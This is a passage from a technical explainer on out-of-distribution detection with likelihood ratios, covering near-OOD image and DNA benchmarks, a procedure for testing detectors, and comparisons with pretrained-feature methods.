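Suppose an input has ten semantic parts and a background that cancels completely in the ratio. As in the earlier ten-symbol example, each familiar part adds log(0.9/0.3) = +1.10 to the LLR, and each unfamiliar part adds log(0.1/0.3) = −1.10. All ten parts of an ID input are familiar, so ID scores average 11.0, and each unfamiliar part lowers the average by 2.2. Suppose also that individual scores are normally distributed around their average, with a standard deviation of 4 for both ID and OOD inputs.

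| Unfamiliar parts | Mean LLR of OOD inputs | AUROC | OOD inputs accepted when 95% of ID inputs pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −11.0 | above 0.999 | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 0 | 0.97 | 14% |
| 2 | 6.6 | 0.78 | 71% |
| 1 | 8.8 | 0.65 | 86% |

House numbers resemble the case in the top row, and wolves resemble those in the bottom two rows. The standard deviation of 4 is an assumption, but halving it would raise the AUROC in the last row to only 0.78.

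Much of the variation in real scores has little to do with class. Schirrmeister and colleagues ranked 120,000 general photographs by the likelihood ratio between a CIFAR-10 model and their general model. The twelve highest-scoring pictures were mostly simple and bluish, and only some showed birds or planes. A score that rises with the amount of blue can still separate animals from house numbers, but it is much less useful for separating known birds from new ones, because the colour of the sky can easily affect the score more than the shape of a beak does.

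Adding up many small differences also helps much less on near data than on distant data. In the earlier calculation, a difference of 0.05 at each of 3,072 positions gave an AUROC of 0.975. If only a tenth of the positions differ, the gap between the average totals falls from 154 to 15, but the standard deviation of the totals stays at about 55, so the AUROC drops to 0.58.

### How well the comparison model predicts the new classes

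The choice of denominator can make this problem better or worse. For an OOD input with one unfamiliar part, changing only the probabilities that the comparison model assigns to that part can have either effect.

| Comparison model | Probability of the new pattern | Probability of the familiar pattern | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the new class | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Treats both patterns alike | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
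| Predicts the new pattern no better than the in-distribution model | 0.3 for familiar parts only; 0.1 here | 0.3 | 0.58 |

The top row slightly understates detection performance, because a comparison model that had learned the new class would also predict the nine shared parts as well as the in-distribution model does. Those parts would then cancel in the ratio, removing much of the spread they cause.

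A comparison model trained on broad data may be closer to the bottom row. Wolves are a tiny share of a large photo collection, while the CIFAR-10 model has trained on thousands of dogs, so it may predict a wolf at least as well as the comparison model does. The average LLR measures how much worse the comparison model fits the inputs than the in-distribution model does, so new classes can then score above zero, as known ones do.

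The code lengths that Schirrmeister and colleagues report fit this account. The last column below shows the difference multiplied by 3,072, the number of colour values in an image.

| Test images | General Glow, bits per dimension | Glow fine-tuned on the same dataset | Average LLR per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 2.34 | 2.06 | about 860 bits |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.41 | 3.36 | about 150 bits |
| CIFAR-100 | 3.43 | 3.39 | about 120 bits |

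A model specialised on house numbers has a large advantage over the general one, and with SVHN as the ID data the ratio detected both CIFAR sets with an AUROC of 1.000. The advantage is very small on CIFAR-100, where a Glow trained from scratch needed 3.43 bits per dimension, the same as the general model. This leaves little margin for detecting new classes, and a model of one CIFAR set probably keeps part of its advantage on the other.

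Other denominators have similar problems. A background model trained on corrupted images has no examples of the new classes in its training data. A pretrained language model is less affected, since it probably predicts most unfamiliar requests well, but Zhang and colleagues' ratio still did worse on CLINC150 than on the two easier sets of requests.

### CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100

The same two CIFAR sets give the clearest test on images. These are the AUROCs from Schirrmeister and colleagues, with SVHN for comparison:

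| ID against OOD | Glow likelihood | Glow, ratio with PNG | Glow, ratio with general Glow | PixelCNN++, ratio with general PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.635 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.441 | 0.528 | 0.545 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | 0.103 | 0.684 | 0.874 | 0.900 |

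On SVHN, plain likelihood ranks the images backwards, giving them higher likelihood than in-distribution images, and most of the ratio's success there comes from removing that reversal. On the near pairs, plain likelihood is at chance. The two CIFAR sets have similar low-level statistics, so there is no reversal to remove, and the ratio can only separate them by semantic content.

The result also depends on which dataset the model was trained on. CIFAR-100 includes flowers, fruit and furniture, which look unlike anything in CIFAR-10. But a model trained on CIFAR-100 has been trained on many mammals and vehicles, so the dogs and trucks in CIFAR-10 contain few unfamiliar parts. CIFAR-100 is also more varied and closer to the general photographs, so the two models in the ratio differ less when one is trained on it.

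Focusing on higher-level features doesn't solve the problem. Havtorn and colleagues found that networks trained on clothes and on digits extracted strongly correlated features in their early layers and less correlated ones in later layers, which is why scores based on later layers can detect distant data. But two sets of animal photographs may well share the later features too. Glow's final-scale score reached 0.929 on SVHN but only 0.600 on CIFAR-100.

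The outlier loss helped much more. It trains the in-distribution model to give general photographs less probability. For the version with class labels, Schirrmeister and colleagues gave each class its own Gaussian in Glow's hidden space and treated images from the other classes as additional outliers. The last column shows results for a classifier trained on both labels and outlier images, which flags inputs whose class probabilities have high entropy.

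| ID against OOD | Ratio alone | Ratio, outlier loss | Ratio, outlier loss and labels | Classifier, outliers and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.668 | 0.845 | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.528 | 0.598 | 0.649 | 0.757 |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.939 | 0.986 | 0.986 | 0.984 |

For CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, the outlier loss added 0.177 to the score and the class labels added another 0.029. Little of this gain comes from the ratio. With the outlier loss, the in-distribution model's likelihood alone scored 0.849, slightly more than the ratio. A binary classifier trained to tell in-distribution images from general photographs, without class labels or a generative model, scored 0.89. It scored 0.70 when CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution set and CIFAR-10 was the out-of-distribution set.

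The outlier images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and both CIFAR datasets are labelled subsets of that collection, so the training probably included pictures of the classes that were supposed to be new. Even with this advantage, every method in the table had difficulty distinguishing CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

### New bacteria

Ren and colleagues developed their likelihood ratio for a near-OOD problem, recognising DNA from bacteria that nobody had catalogued when the classifier was trained. Their 2019 paper cites estimates that 60% to 80% of the sequences in real samples come from such bacteria.

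The ten ID classes are genera discovered before 2011, including *Salmonella*, *Streptococcus* and *Escherichia*. Sixty genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 served as OOD data for tuning, and sixty discovered later served as OOD data for the final test. The ID test sequences came from new genomes of the ten ID genera, so they did not repeat the training genomes. Each input was a 250-letter fragment. The ID and OOD genera are mixed across the bacterial family tree, so many OOD genera have close relatives among the ID genera.

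The in-distribution model, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network), predicted the next DNA letter correctly 45% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Its likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C. This share ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria, and related groups tend to have similar values. An unknown bacterium with none of the patterns typical of the known genera could therefore get a higher likelihood than a known one if it had the right GC-content. The likelihood ratio was roughly independent of GC-content.

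| Score | AUROC | OOD sequences accepted when 80% of ID sequences pass |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.626 | 66.1% |
| Ratio, noise only | 0.732 | 53.4% |
| Ratio, noise and L2 | 0.755 | 47.4% |
| Maximum class probability | 0.634 | 66.9% |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.695 | 57.0% |
| ODIN, adapted to DNA | 0.697 | 55.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.525 | 74.7% |

(ODIN is a version of the maximum class probability that softens the softmax and slightly perturbs the network's input, or here the input to its last layer.)

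The ratio beat every baseline in the paper, including several not listed here, but its AUROC of 0.755 is still poor for practical use. If 70% of incoming sequences come from unknown bacteria, about 58% of the sequences accepted at the threshold in the last column would still be unknowns. Using a classifier's confidence instead would have given worse results, so the weakness on near data was due to the task as much as to the method.

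More distant genera tended to be easier to detect. Ren and colleagues measured the genetic distance from each new genus to the nearest known genus by comparing how often short DNA sequences occur in the two genomes. The correlation between this distance and the AUROC for the genus was 0.570 for the ratio and 0.277 for the ensemble of 20 classifiers. This pattern is expected if more distant genera have more unfamiliar parts. However, the distance measure isn't fully independent of the model, since an LSTM also learns which short sequences are common. The correlation for the ratio also leaves two-thirds of the variation between genera unexplained.

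Two recent DNA experiments look more encouraging, but they test more distant data. *METAGENE-1* (2025) introduces a large model trained on mixed DNA from wastewater. Its loss per letter clearly separated 100-letter wastewater sequences from human and mouse DNA, although these ID sequences came from the training data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026), models trained on human sequences were less certain on viral ones. The viral sequences contain more A and T, so a detector could succeed there on composition alone, which the bacterial benchmark makes difficult.

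### Later models on the same benchmark

In 2021, Fort and colleagues tested BERT on the same bacteria data. They trained it to fill in hidden letters of DNA, then fine-tuned it to classify the ten known genera. It reached an AUROC of 0.775 with Mahalanobis distance and 0.735 with maximum class probability. They present this in the abstract as an improvement from 66% to 77%, but the 66% comes from an earlier classifier. The likelihood ratio had already reached 0.755, so Mahalanobis distance improves on it by only 0.02.

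Even this gain depended on the unlabelled tuning data. The team added that data to BERT's pretraining and also used it, including its OOD sequences, to choose which saved version of the network to test. In their work on relative Mahalanobis distance, Ren and colleagues show how much the choice of version matters. The score peaked at 0.775 early in fine-tuning, when the network classified known bacteria with 84.0% accuracy, and then fell to 0.559, much as it had for the network trained from scratch. The relative score and the maximum class probability also ended below the 2019 ratio.

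Examples of the new bacteria made a much larger difference. Fort and colleagues trained a small classifier on BERT's features, adding a few sequences from each of the 60 new genera in the test set. Ten labelled sequences per genus raised the AUROC to 0.86, and the best result, with no more than 100 per genus, was 0.885. These figures are for a classifier trained on examples of every new genus, so they don't measure how well it would detect an unknown one.

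### Using class labels

For anyone who already has class labels, the cheapest improvement may be to use them in the numerator. Bai, Ren and Sun, in *MLR-OOD*, train one LSTM for each known genus and take the highest likelihood among them. Their score is

LLR(x) = max_k log p_k(x) − Σ_w N_w log(N_w / N_w⁻),

where N_w is the number of times a short word w occurs in x, and N_w⁻ is the count for the same word without its last letter. The second term is the log-likelihood of the sequence under a Markov chain, a model that predicts each letter from the few before it. Bai and colleagues fit this chain to the test sequence itself, so it needs neither training data nor a mutation rate. The result is a ratio in form only, because a "model" that changes with every input isn't a single probability distribution.

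The simplest version of the chain uses only letter frequencies. Under it, a 250-letter sequence with equal shares of the four letters has a log-likelihood of −347, while one with 40% A, 40% T, 10% C and 10% G has a log-likelihood of −298. The second sequence's higher value in the denominator offsets the advantage it gains in the numerator from being easier to predict.

On the same bacteria, the highest class likelihood alone clearly outperformed the 2019 ratio, and adding the Markov chain improved the results further. On plasmids (small loops of DNA separate from the main genome) and viruses, the chain made almost no difference. Bai and colleagues conclude that separate models for the known classes are the main reason for the improvement. A single model of all ten genera probably gives high likelihood to sequences that combine patterns from several genera, whereas a sequence must match one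 genus throughout to score well under that genus's model.

But labels do not help every score. On plasmids and viruses, an ordinary classifier was more confident about OOD sequences than about ID ones. The clearest recent evidence for labels comes from text. A method with intent labels easily beat the ratio on CLINC150 in the 2025 comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

### Closer outliers and richer features

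Outlier data help most when they resemble the outliers the detector will receive. Fort and colleagues used a fine-tuned ViT and ten labelled images from each CIFAR-10 class to raise the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 to 0.995. A lab that keeps finding new bacteria could reasonably collect a few examples of each and retrain. Retraining would not help detect a new class when it first appears, unless that class resembles an earlier one.

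Richer features don't require labels for the new classes, and on images they have helped more than any change of denominator. Without outlier examples, the ViT scored 0.962 on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, up from a previous best of about 0.85. A version pretrained without labels scored 0.888, while one pretrained with labels and stopped at a similar classification accuracy scored 0.931, so the pretraining labels account for some of the gain. Those labels came from ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes, including cats, trucks and most other things in CIFAR-10. The classifier wasn't trained on the OOD classes, but its features were learned from images that included the same kinds of objects. A truly new kind of object may be harder to detect.

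A more flexible density model does not make up for poor features. When Ren and colleagues replaced the Gaussians in their relative score with normalizing flows, the AUROC for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 fell from 0.810 to 0.783. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises the concern that the relative score becomes less effective in high dimensions because correlations between features are hard to estimate.

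In results from 2025 and 2026, NegRefine and the one-step density-ratio estimator still scored lower on near data than on far data. On near data, NegRefine scored 0.819 and the estimator 0.86. Both scores are higher than the general-image ratio's 0.668, but they come from different test sets, so they aren't directly comparable.

### More evidence for each decision

If the spread of scores is the problem, a longer input or a group of inputs can reduce it. Bai and colleagues split longer DNA sequences into 250-letter fragments and averaged the fragments' scores. For bacteria, their AUROC exceeded 0.9 once sequences reached 1,000 letters, which many sequences assembled from real samples do. A gain of this size is plausible, because averaging four independent scores halves their standard deviation, which would raise an AUROC of 0.755 to about 0.92. Fragments of one genome aren't independent,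 so the actual gain from length alone should be somewhat smaller.

*Thinking in Groups* (2024) applies the same principle to sets of inputs. It uses the features of an image network to test whether a group of 100 inputs differs from a reference set. Most comparisons between strains of bacteria showed a significant difference, except when both strains belonged to the same species. In the ten-part example, averaging 100 independent inputs with one unfamiliar part each would raise the AUROC from 0.65 to above 0.999. But every input in the group has to come from the same source, so grouping suits a bacterial culture or a new camera and doesn't help detect a single odd photograph in a mixed stream.

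Some near data are identical to in-distribution data, so no score can separate them. Fujisawa and Imai (2026), in *Performance and Limitations of Out‐Of‐Distribution Detection for Insect DNA Barcoding*, studied a stretch of DNA that biologists use to identify animal species. They took 34,408 sequences from 20 insect genera and treated species with fewer than 15 specimens as unknown. Among sequences from these unknown species, 6.1% were identical to a sequence from a known species at a length of 650 letters, and 16.1% were at 150 letters.

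They did not test likelihood ratios, but any method that uses only the sequence gives identical inputs identical scores. With thresholds set to accept 95% of known specimens, a neural network missed 12.8% of the unknown ones when sequences were 650 letters long and 15.6% when they were 150 letters long. The 15.6% is slightly below the share of identical sequences, which is possible because the detector also rejects some known specimens. Better scoring could still help with the long sequences but hardly at all with the short ones.

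Fujisawa and Imai also found that detectors missed more unknown specimens in genera whose species vary more internally, and fewer in genera whose closest species are further apart. These two quantities set the AUROC in the ten-part example. When sequences are identical, they suggest reading a longer stretch of DNA or adding other information, such as where the insect was caught.

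## Testing a detector and deciding whether to use it

Published AUROCs are a poor guide to how well a likelihood ratio will perform in a new setting, because results depend heavily on the comparison model, the network and the kind of OOD data. Anyone planning to deploy one should first test it on their own data and compare it with simpler methods.

### A test procedure

1. Decide which inputs the detector should reject. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, separate OOD detection from misclassification detection, which looks for wrong answers on ID inputs, and from several other neighbouring tasks. A hospital might want to reject scans from a new machine, or it might prefer a classifier that reads them correctly. These goals can conflict. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to be uncertain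 about a set of outlier images, and its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

2. Check the OOD test set for known classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, point out that one common OOD set for ImageNet contains pictures of pastry dough, although "dough" is an ImageNet class. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose OOD set included a class from the training data. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

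3. Include near and far OOD sets. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, sort datasets by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space, so the grouping doesn't rest on convention. SVHN comes out at a middle distance from CIFAR-10, with textures and scenes further away.

4. Run every dataset pair in both directions, training on each dataset in turn. If that costs too much, include some OOD sets that are simpler than the training data and some that are more complex.

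5. Correlate the score with nuisances such as text length, compressed file size and brightness, as Ren and colleagues did with GC-content. Use ID inputs only, because in a mixed sample any two properties that differ between the datasets will correlate. Then try each nuisance as a detector by itself. If file size alone does nearly as well as the ratio, the test hasn't shown that the ratio responds to meaning. Some nuisances are easy to remove. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, shrank all their small-image datasets to 32 × 32 pixels before enlarging them, so that resolution could not give the dataset away.

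6. Tune on OOD data that do not appear in the final test. Ren and colleagues tuned on one set of new bacteria and tested on others discovered later, which imitates what happens after deployment. Barkley and colleagues were less strict. They chose a noise level for one of their detectors on SVHN against CelebA, then included CelebA against SVHN in their results.

7. Fix the threshold on ID data that neither model trained on. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a target of 5% false alarms, the true rate will usually fall between 3.6% and 6.4%. A target of 0.1% needs tens of thousands of inputs.

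### Reversed pairs

Step 4 matters because a correction that helps in one direction can do harm in the other. Li and colleagues, in *Resultant* (a different group from the one in step 1), explain this with a simple measure. Define the gap of a score as its mean on ID inputs minus its mean on OOD inputs. For a likelihood ratio,

gap of LLR = gap of log p_in − gap of log p_comp.

Dividing by the comparison model's likelihood widens the gap between ID and OOD scores only if that model gives the OOD inputs a higher average likelihood than the ID inputs. This is true when CIFAR-10 is the ID data and SVHN's house numbers are the OOD data, because house numbers are easier for almost any image model to predict than CIFAR-10's photographs. When SVHN is the ID data and CIFAR-10 is the OOD data, the division narrows the gap.

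If the comparison model stays the same when the ID and OOD datasets are swapped, dividing by it has equal and opposite effects on the gap between them. The general-image Glow described earlier encodes CIFAR-10 at 3.41 bits per dimension and SVHN at 2.34. Dividing by it therefore widens the gap by 1.07 bits per dimension when CIFAR-10 is the ID data and narrows it by 1.07 when SVHN is. A background model trained on corrupted ID data changes when the datasets are swapped, so its two effects need not be equal and opposite.

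A narrower gap does not always mean worse detection. With SVHN as the ID data, plain likelihood already has a wide gap, and dividing also reduces the spread of the scores, so the general-image ratio still detected CIFAR-10 perfectly. The gap also depends on scale, since multiplying a log-likelihood by ten makes its gap ten times as wide without changing how it ranks inputs. The sign of the effect is a useful warning, but only the AUROC in both directions shows how well the detector works.

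Li and colleagues measured it for several scores, all computed with VAEs:

| AUROC | CIFAR-10 against SVHN | SVHN against CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | MNIST against Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.249 | 0.999 | 0.235 | 0.999 |
| Ratio with a background model | 0.298 | 0.979 | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| Ratio with PNG | 0.757 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| Hierarchical VAE ratio | 0.891 | 0.642 | 0.984 | 0.805 |
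| Hierarchical VAE ratio, adaptive version | 0.942 | 0.347 | 0.980 | 0.830 |
| *Resultant* | 0.945 | 0.999 | 0.992 | 0.999 |

The adaptive ratio shows most clearly why results on a single dataset pair can mislead. It is among the best scores for detecting SVHN images with a model trained on CIFAR-10, the pair that most papers report. When the two datasets are swapped, it does worse than chance, while plain likelihood is almost perfect.

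The analysis suggests that the background model could hurt detection on the reversed pair, but it lowers the result there by only 0.02. With a VAE it hardly helps in the usual direction either, although it worked well there with PixelCNN++. The generative model matters as much as the correction. The PNG correction does almost no harm in this table, but with Glow it clearly hurt detection on SVHN against CIFAR-10. Havtorn and colleagues' own, larger hierarchical VAE also did far better on that pair than the one used here.

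The *Resultant* score avoids the problem by penalising images that are either simpler or more complex than the average training image. Its correction is largest at that average and shrinks as complexity moves away from it. The score also replaces the VAE's standard prior with one fitted to the hidden variables of the training data. It is no longer a likelihood ratio, and it partly detects unusual complexity instead of new content. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, it scored only 0.530 on road signs and, more surprisingly, 0.801 on images of a single colour.

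### From AUROC to alarms

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are OOD. A detector catches half of those 100 inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It raises 545 alarms, of which 50 are correct, so a reviewer has to check about eleven flagged inputs for each one that is OOD.

This detector has a respectable AUROC. If the ID and OOD scores follow bell curves of equal width, it is 0.88, which is higher than most ratios achieve on near-OOD data. Published results are similar. Ding and colleagues, who compute the likelihood of an image's features instead of its pixels, report an AUROC of 0.914 and an FPR@95 of 40% on ImageNet-O, a near-OOD set. In the example, their detector would raise 555 alarms, 60 of them correct.

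A stricter threshold makes each alarm more trustworthy but misses more OOD inputs. For the same two bell curves:

| Share of ID inputs flagged | OOD inputs caught, out of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 495 | 9% |
| 1% | 25 | 99 | 20% |
| 0.1% | 7 | 10 | about 40% |

The share of OOD inputs can matter more than the choice of detector. At the threshold that accepts 80% of known bacterial sequences, the ratio of Ren and colleagues detects about 53% of unknown ones. If 70% of the sequences in a sample are unknown, 86% of its alarms are correct, but if only 1% are unknown, fewer than 3% of its alarms are correct. The AUROC is 0.755 in both cases. Ren and colleagues tested on equal numbers of known and unknown sequences, so their AUPRC of 0.719 doesn't apply to either case.

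The cost of each kind of error belongs in the calculation too. Let α be the share of inputs that are OOD, c_miss the cost of accepting an OOD input, and c_false the cost of flagging an ID input. With the true densities, the cheapest policy flags x when

LLR(x) < log [ α · c_miss / ((1 − α) · c_false) ].

With α = 0.01, the threshold is zero if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and −2.3 if it is ten times as bad. Ratios from real image models can be off by hundreds, so this formula won't give a usable threshold directly. But it shows why a threshold that suits one hospital may be wrong for another with the same scanner and the same model.

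### Do benchmarks measure new classes or new styles?

A detector that separates ImageNet from another photo collection might be responding to new objects or to differences in how people chose and cropped the pictures. Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to separate these two explanations. It has 31,807 images in 637 classes, all from the larger collection that ImageNet came from, so the two sets look alike. The team left out every class that contains an ImageNet class or falls inside one. They also spent 20 hours removing classes that people could confuse with ImageNet's, such as viola with violin.

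One study compared nine detectors that use a classifier's logits or features with the maximum class probability, averaging results over 13 networks. The best detector beat this baseline by 0.055 on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, but none beat it by as much as 0.01 on ImageNet-OOD.

Style had a large effect on the same detectors. Yang and colleagues treated ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles such as paintings and cartoons, as ID data and ImageNet-OOD as OOD data. ViM, a detector that combines features and logits, had an AUROC of 0.359, so it usually rated a painting of a known object as more likely to be OOD than a photograph of an unknown one. The maximum class probability had an AUROC of 0.480. They also tested networks with random weights. These networks have learned nothing and so have no ID data, which means every AUROC should be about 0.5. This was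 true on ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors still treated blurred photographs as OOD and noisy ones as ID.

Another part of the apparent progress on older benchmarks came from higher scores for ID images that the classifier got wrong. Using the largest logit as the score, instead of the largest class probability, mostly raised these scores and hardly changed the ranking of OOD images. This improves the AUROC when the test treats every ID image as one the detector should accept. When misclassified ID images should be rejected, the largest class probability does better, at 0.869 against 0.841. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier avoid the issue by comparing OOD inputs only with ID inputs that the classifier labels correctly.

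The newer detectors can reasonably be defended against these criticisms. Some users want to detect a change of style, as with the new scanner. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier found that scores based on the geometry of the features beat class probabilities under stronger shifts, at least for convolutional networks. They also cite a benchmark of medical images on which feature-based methods did better than probability-based ones in most scenarios. ImageNet-OOD also leaves out all living things. Yang and colleagues had a good reason to exclude them, because the label hierarchy does not record that "herbivore" includes cattle. But many systems will meet near-OOD inputs such as a new breed of dog or a new species of mushroom.

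None of the nine detectors is a ratio of generative models, so the results do not apply directly to such ratios. Ratios show a similar pattern, though, with large gains on house numbers and small ones on CIFAR-100. A sensible precaution is to add examples of known classes in a new style to the test and count how many the detector flags. Whether those flags are errors depends on the decision in step 1.

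### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues object more broadly that better benchmarks and scores cannot fix a detector built on a classifier. Distance in feature space measures whether an input's features are unusual, and class probabilities measure the model's uncertainty about which known label to give. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution.

Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is correct and the classifier is rightly uncertain. In their experiments, uncertainty scores separated these ID photographs from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 0.6. To test the features, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that sees both ID and OOD features during training. Even the oracle could not fully separate the harder datasets. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is a little strong, since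 a nonlinear classifier might do better on the same features. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average, but the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could choose them in advance.

A generative model that fits the in-distribution (ID) data worse can be better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Suppose ID data follow N(0, 1) and OOD data follow N(2, 1). Likelihood under the correct ID model gives an AUROC of 0.855. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it fit the ID data much worse, but raises the AUROC to 0.921, the best possible value for these two distributions.

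A likelihood ratio with the right denominator escapes this objection. In the example,

log p_in(x) − log p_out(x) = 2 − 2x,

which reaches 0.921 with both models correct. Li and colleagues say themselves that the quantity one wants is p(x | OOD) / p(x), and this ranks inputs in the same way as the likelihood ratio, only upside down. Their case against plain likelihood is therefore also the case for a ratio.

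In practice, the objection still applies to the choice of denominator. A designer who wrongly expects novel inputs on the other side of the training data and uses N(−2, 1) as the denominator gets the score 2 + 2x and an AUROC of 0.079. A real ratio measures whether an input looks more like the training data or the comparison data, which is the right test only if the comparison data resemble the OOD inputs that arrive. Li and colleagues found the same limit when they gave a classifier an extra class for unseen things. They trained it with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of the unseen class. It put bottles and cans in the unseen class but could not reliably place hamsters and mice there.

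Ratios built on a classifier's features are more likely to fail, because training may already have discarded the information that distinguishes a new class. Relative Mahalanobis distance is one such ratio, and its denominator describes only ID data. Li and colleagues included it in their tests, where even the best method fell short of the oracle.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* offers a partial reply. Its example of failure came from a faulty benchmark and disappeared once the protocol was fixed, so some bad results are due to the benchmark rather than the method. But it reports a gap between unsupervised detectors and an oracle, and presents its findings as complementary to those of Li and colleagues.

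Studies disagree about whether a better density model makes a better detector. Li and colleagues fitted Gaussians to the features of a ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and gradually replaced the fitted covariance with the identity matrix. Detection improved as the fit got worse. Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models on features from DINOv2, a transformer that learned from images without labels, varying the number of layers, the learning rate and the length of training. They found that models with a better fit were also better detectors. These findings can both be true, because the two studies used different encoders and changed the fit in different ways. Ding and colleagues also report that their method does less well on convolutional networks. Anyone choosing between two density models should therefore compare their detection results as well as their likelihoods.

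### Pretrained features as the main alternative

The strongest alternative to a ratio of pixel models is a simple score on the features of a large pretrained network. Barkley and colleagues' two detectors leave the network unchanged and use no class labels. One fits a single Gaussian to the features of the ID data and measures an input's Mahalanobis distance from the mean. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the features and compares the squared slope of the log-density with its curvature. The result stays fairly constant across ID inputs but shifts for OOD ones.

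The table compares some of their results with the ratios from earlier sections. The image features come from the largest DINOv3 model they tested (DINOv3 is the successor of DINOv2), and the text features come from the language model Qwen3-4B. The third feature result uses ReSCOPED, and the other feature results use Mahalanobis distance.

| AUROC | Ratio | Pretrained features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | 0.939 (general Glow) | 0.983 |
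| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 0.668 (general Glow) | 0.970 |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 0.528 (general Glow) | 0.943 |
| CLINC150 requests | 0.917 (Llama-7B) | 0.903 |

The two approaches perform similarly on house numbers, where the binary classifier trained on general photographs matches the features with a score of 0.982. The features perform much better on images that resemble the training data. Even the best version of the general-image ratio, which used an outlier loss and class labels, reached only 0.874 on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

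On text, the likelihood ratio performs slightly better than feature-based methods. The comparison is rough because the groups prepared the data separately, and the ratio used a larger model and fine-tuned it on the in-distribution requests. It still shows that feature-based methods have not made the ratio obsolete for language models.

In a direct comparison by Barkley and colleagues over six pairs of image datasets, their Mahalanobis score averages 0.991 and the likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues averages 0.368. The comparison is unfair to the ratio, whose figures come from an earlier paper. The figure for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 0.064, while Ren and colleagues reported 0.931.

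The choice of encoder matters more than the choice of score. With ImageNet as the ID data and features from DINOv2, Ding and colleagues found that three label-free scores each averaged between 0.922 and 0.932 over four OOD sets. Switching to MAE, an older encoder, lowered the average for their own likelihood score from 0.932 to 0.638. Claros Olivares and Brockmeier also conclude that the learned feature space largely determines the result. Larger encoders also help. On NINCO, with 200 ImageNet classes as the ID data, the performance of Barkley and colleagues' Mahalanobis score rose from 0.700 with the smallest DINOv3 model they tested to 0.908 with the largest.

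This dependence on the encoder is also the method's weak point. When Ding and colleagues treated images of healthy tissue as ID and images of tumours as OOD, features from an encoder trained on pathology slides gave 0.894, while features from DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs, gave 0.613. Large encoders have also probably seen most of the classes that these benchmarks treat as new, so their results may overstate how well they handle classes they haven't seen. Even with larger encoders, practical detectors still don't match the oracle. With the largest DINOv2, Li and colleagues found an oracle error above 5% on ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical detector did worse.

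### When a ratio is the sensible choice

For ordinary photographs, a likelihood ratio between two pixel models is now hard to justify. Mahalanobis distance on features from a good frozen encoder is far better at detecting out-of-distribution images that resemble the training data, and it needs only one pass per image and no second generative model. It should be the baseline that any ratio method has to beat.

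The ratio is most worth using when a fine-tuned language model and its base model are both available, because scoring a text then takes only one extra pass. Barkley and colleagues' ReSCOPED is faster, adding about 5.4 milliseconds per prompt on a single graphics card, so a feature-based method may suit a system with a tight time limit even where the ratio is a little more accurate. For text, the length check in step 5 is essential with both methods.

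A likelihood ratio is also worth trying when there is plenty of unlabelled data but no good encoder. This was true of bacterial DNA in 2019, and features from a pretrained BERT later did only slightly better than the ratio.

The theoretical case for a ratio is strongest when the user has a good idea of what the OOD inputs will be. Ren and colleagues mention that bacterial samples often contain DNA from the host, such as a human or plant. A laboratory that knows the host can train the comparison model on its genome, which brings the denominator close to the true OOD distribution. An ordinary classifier trained on both kinds of DNA is the obvious alternative, so the test should include it. A ratio that does well only on such distant inputs is still useful for removing them but not for finding new species.
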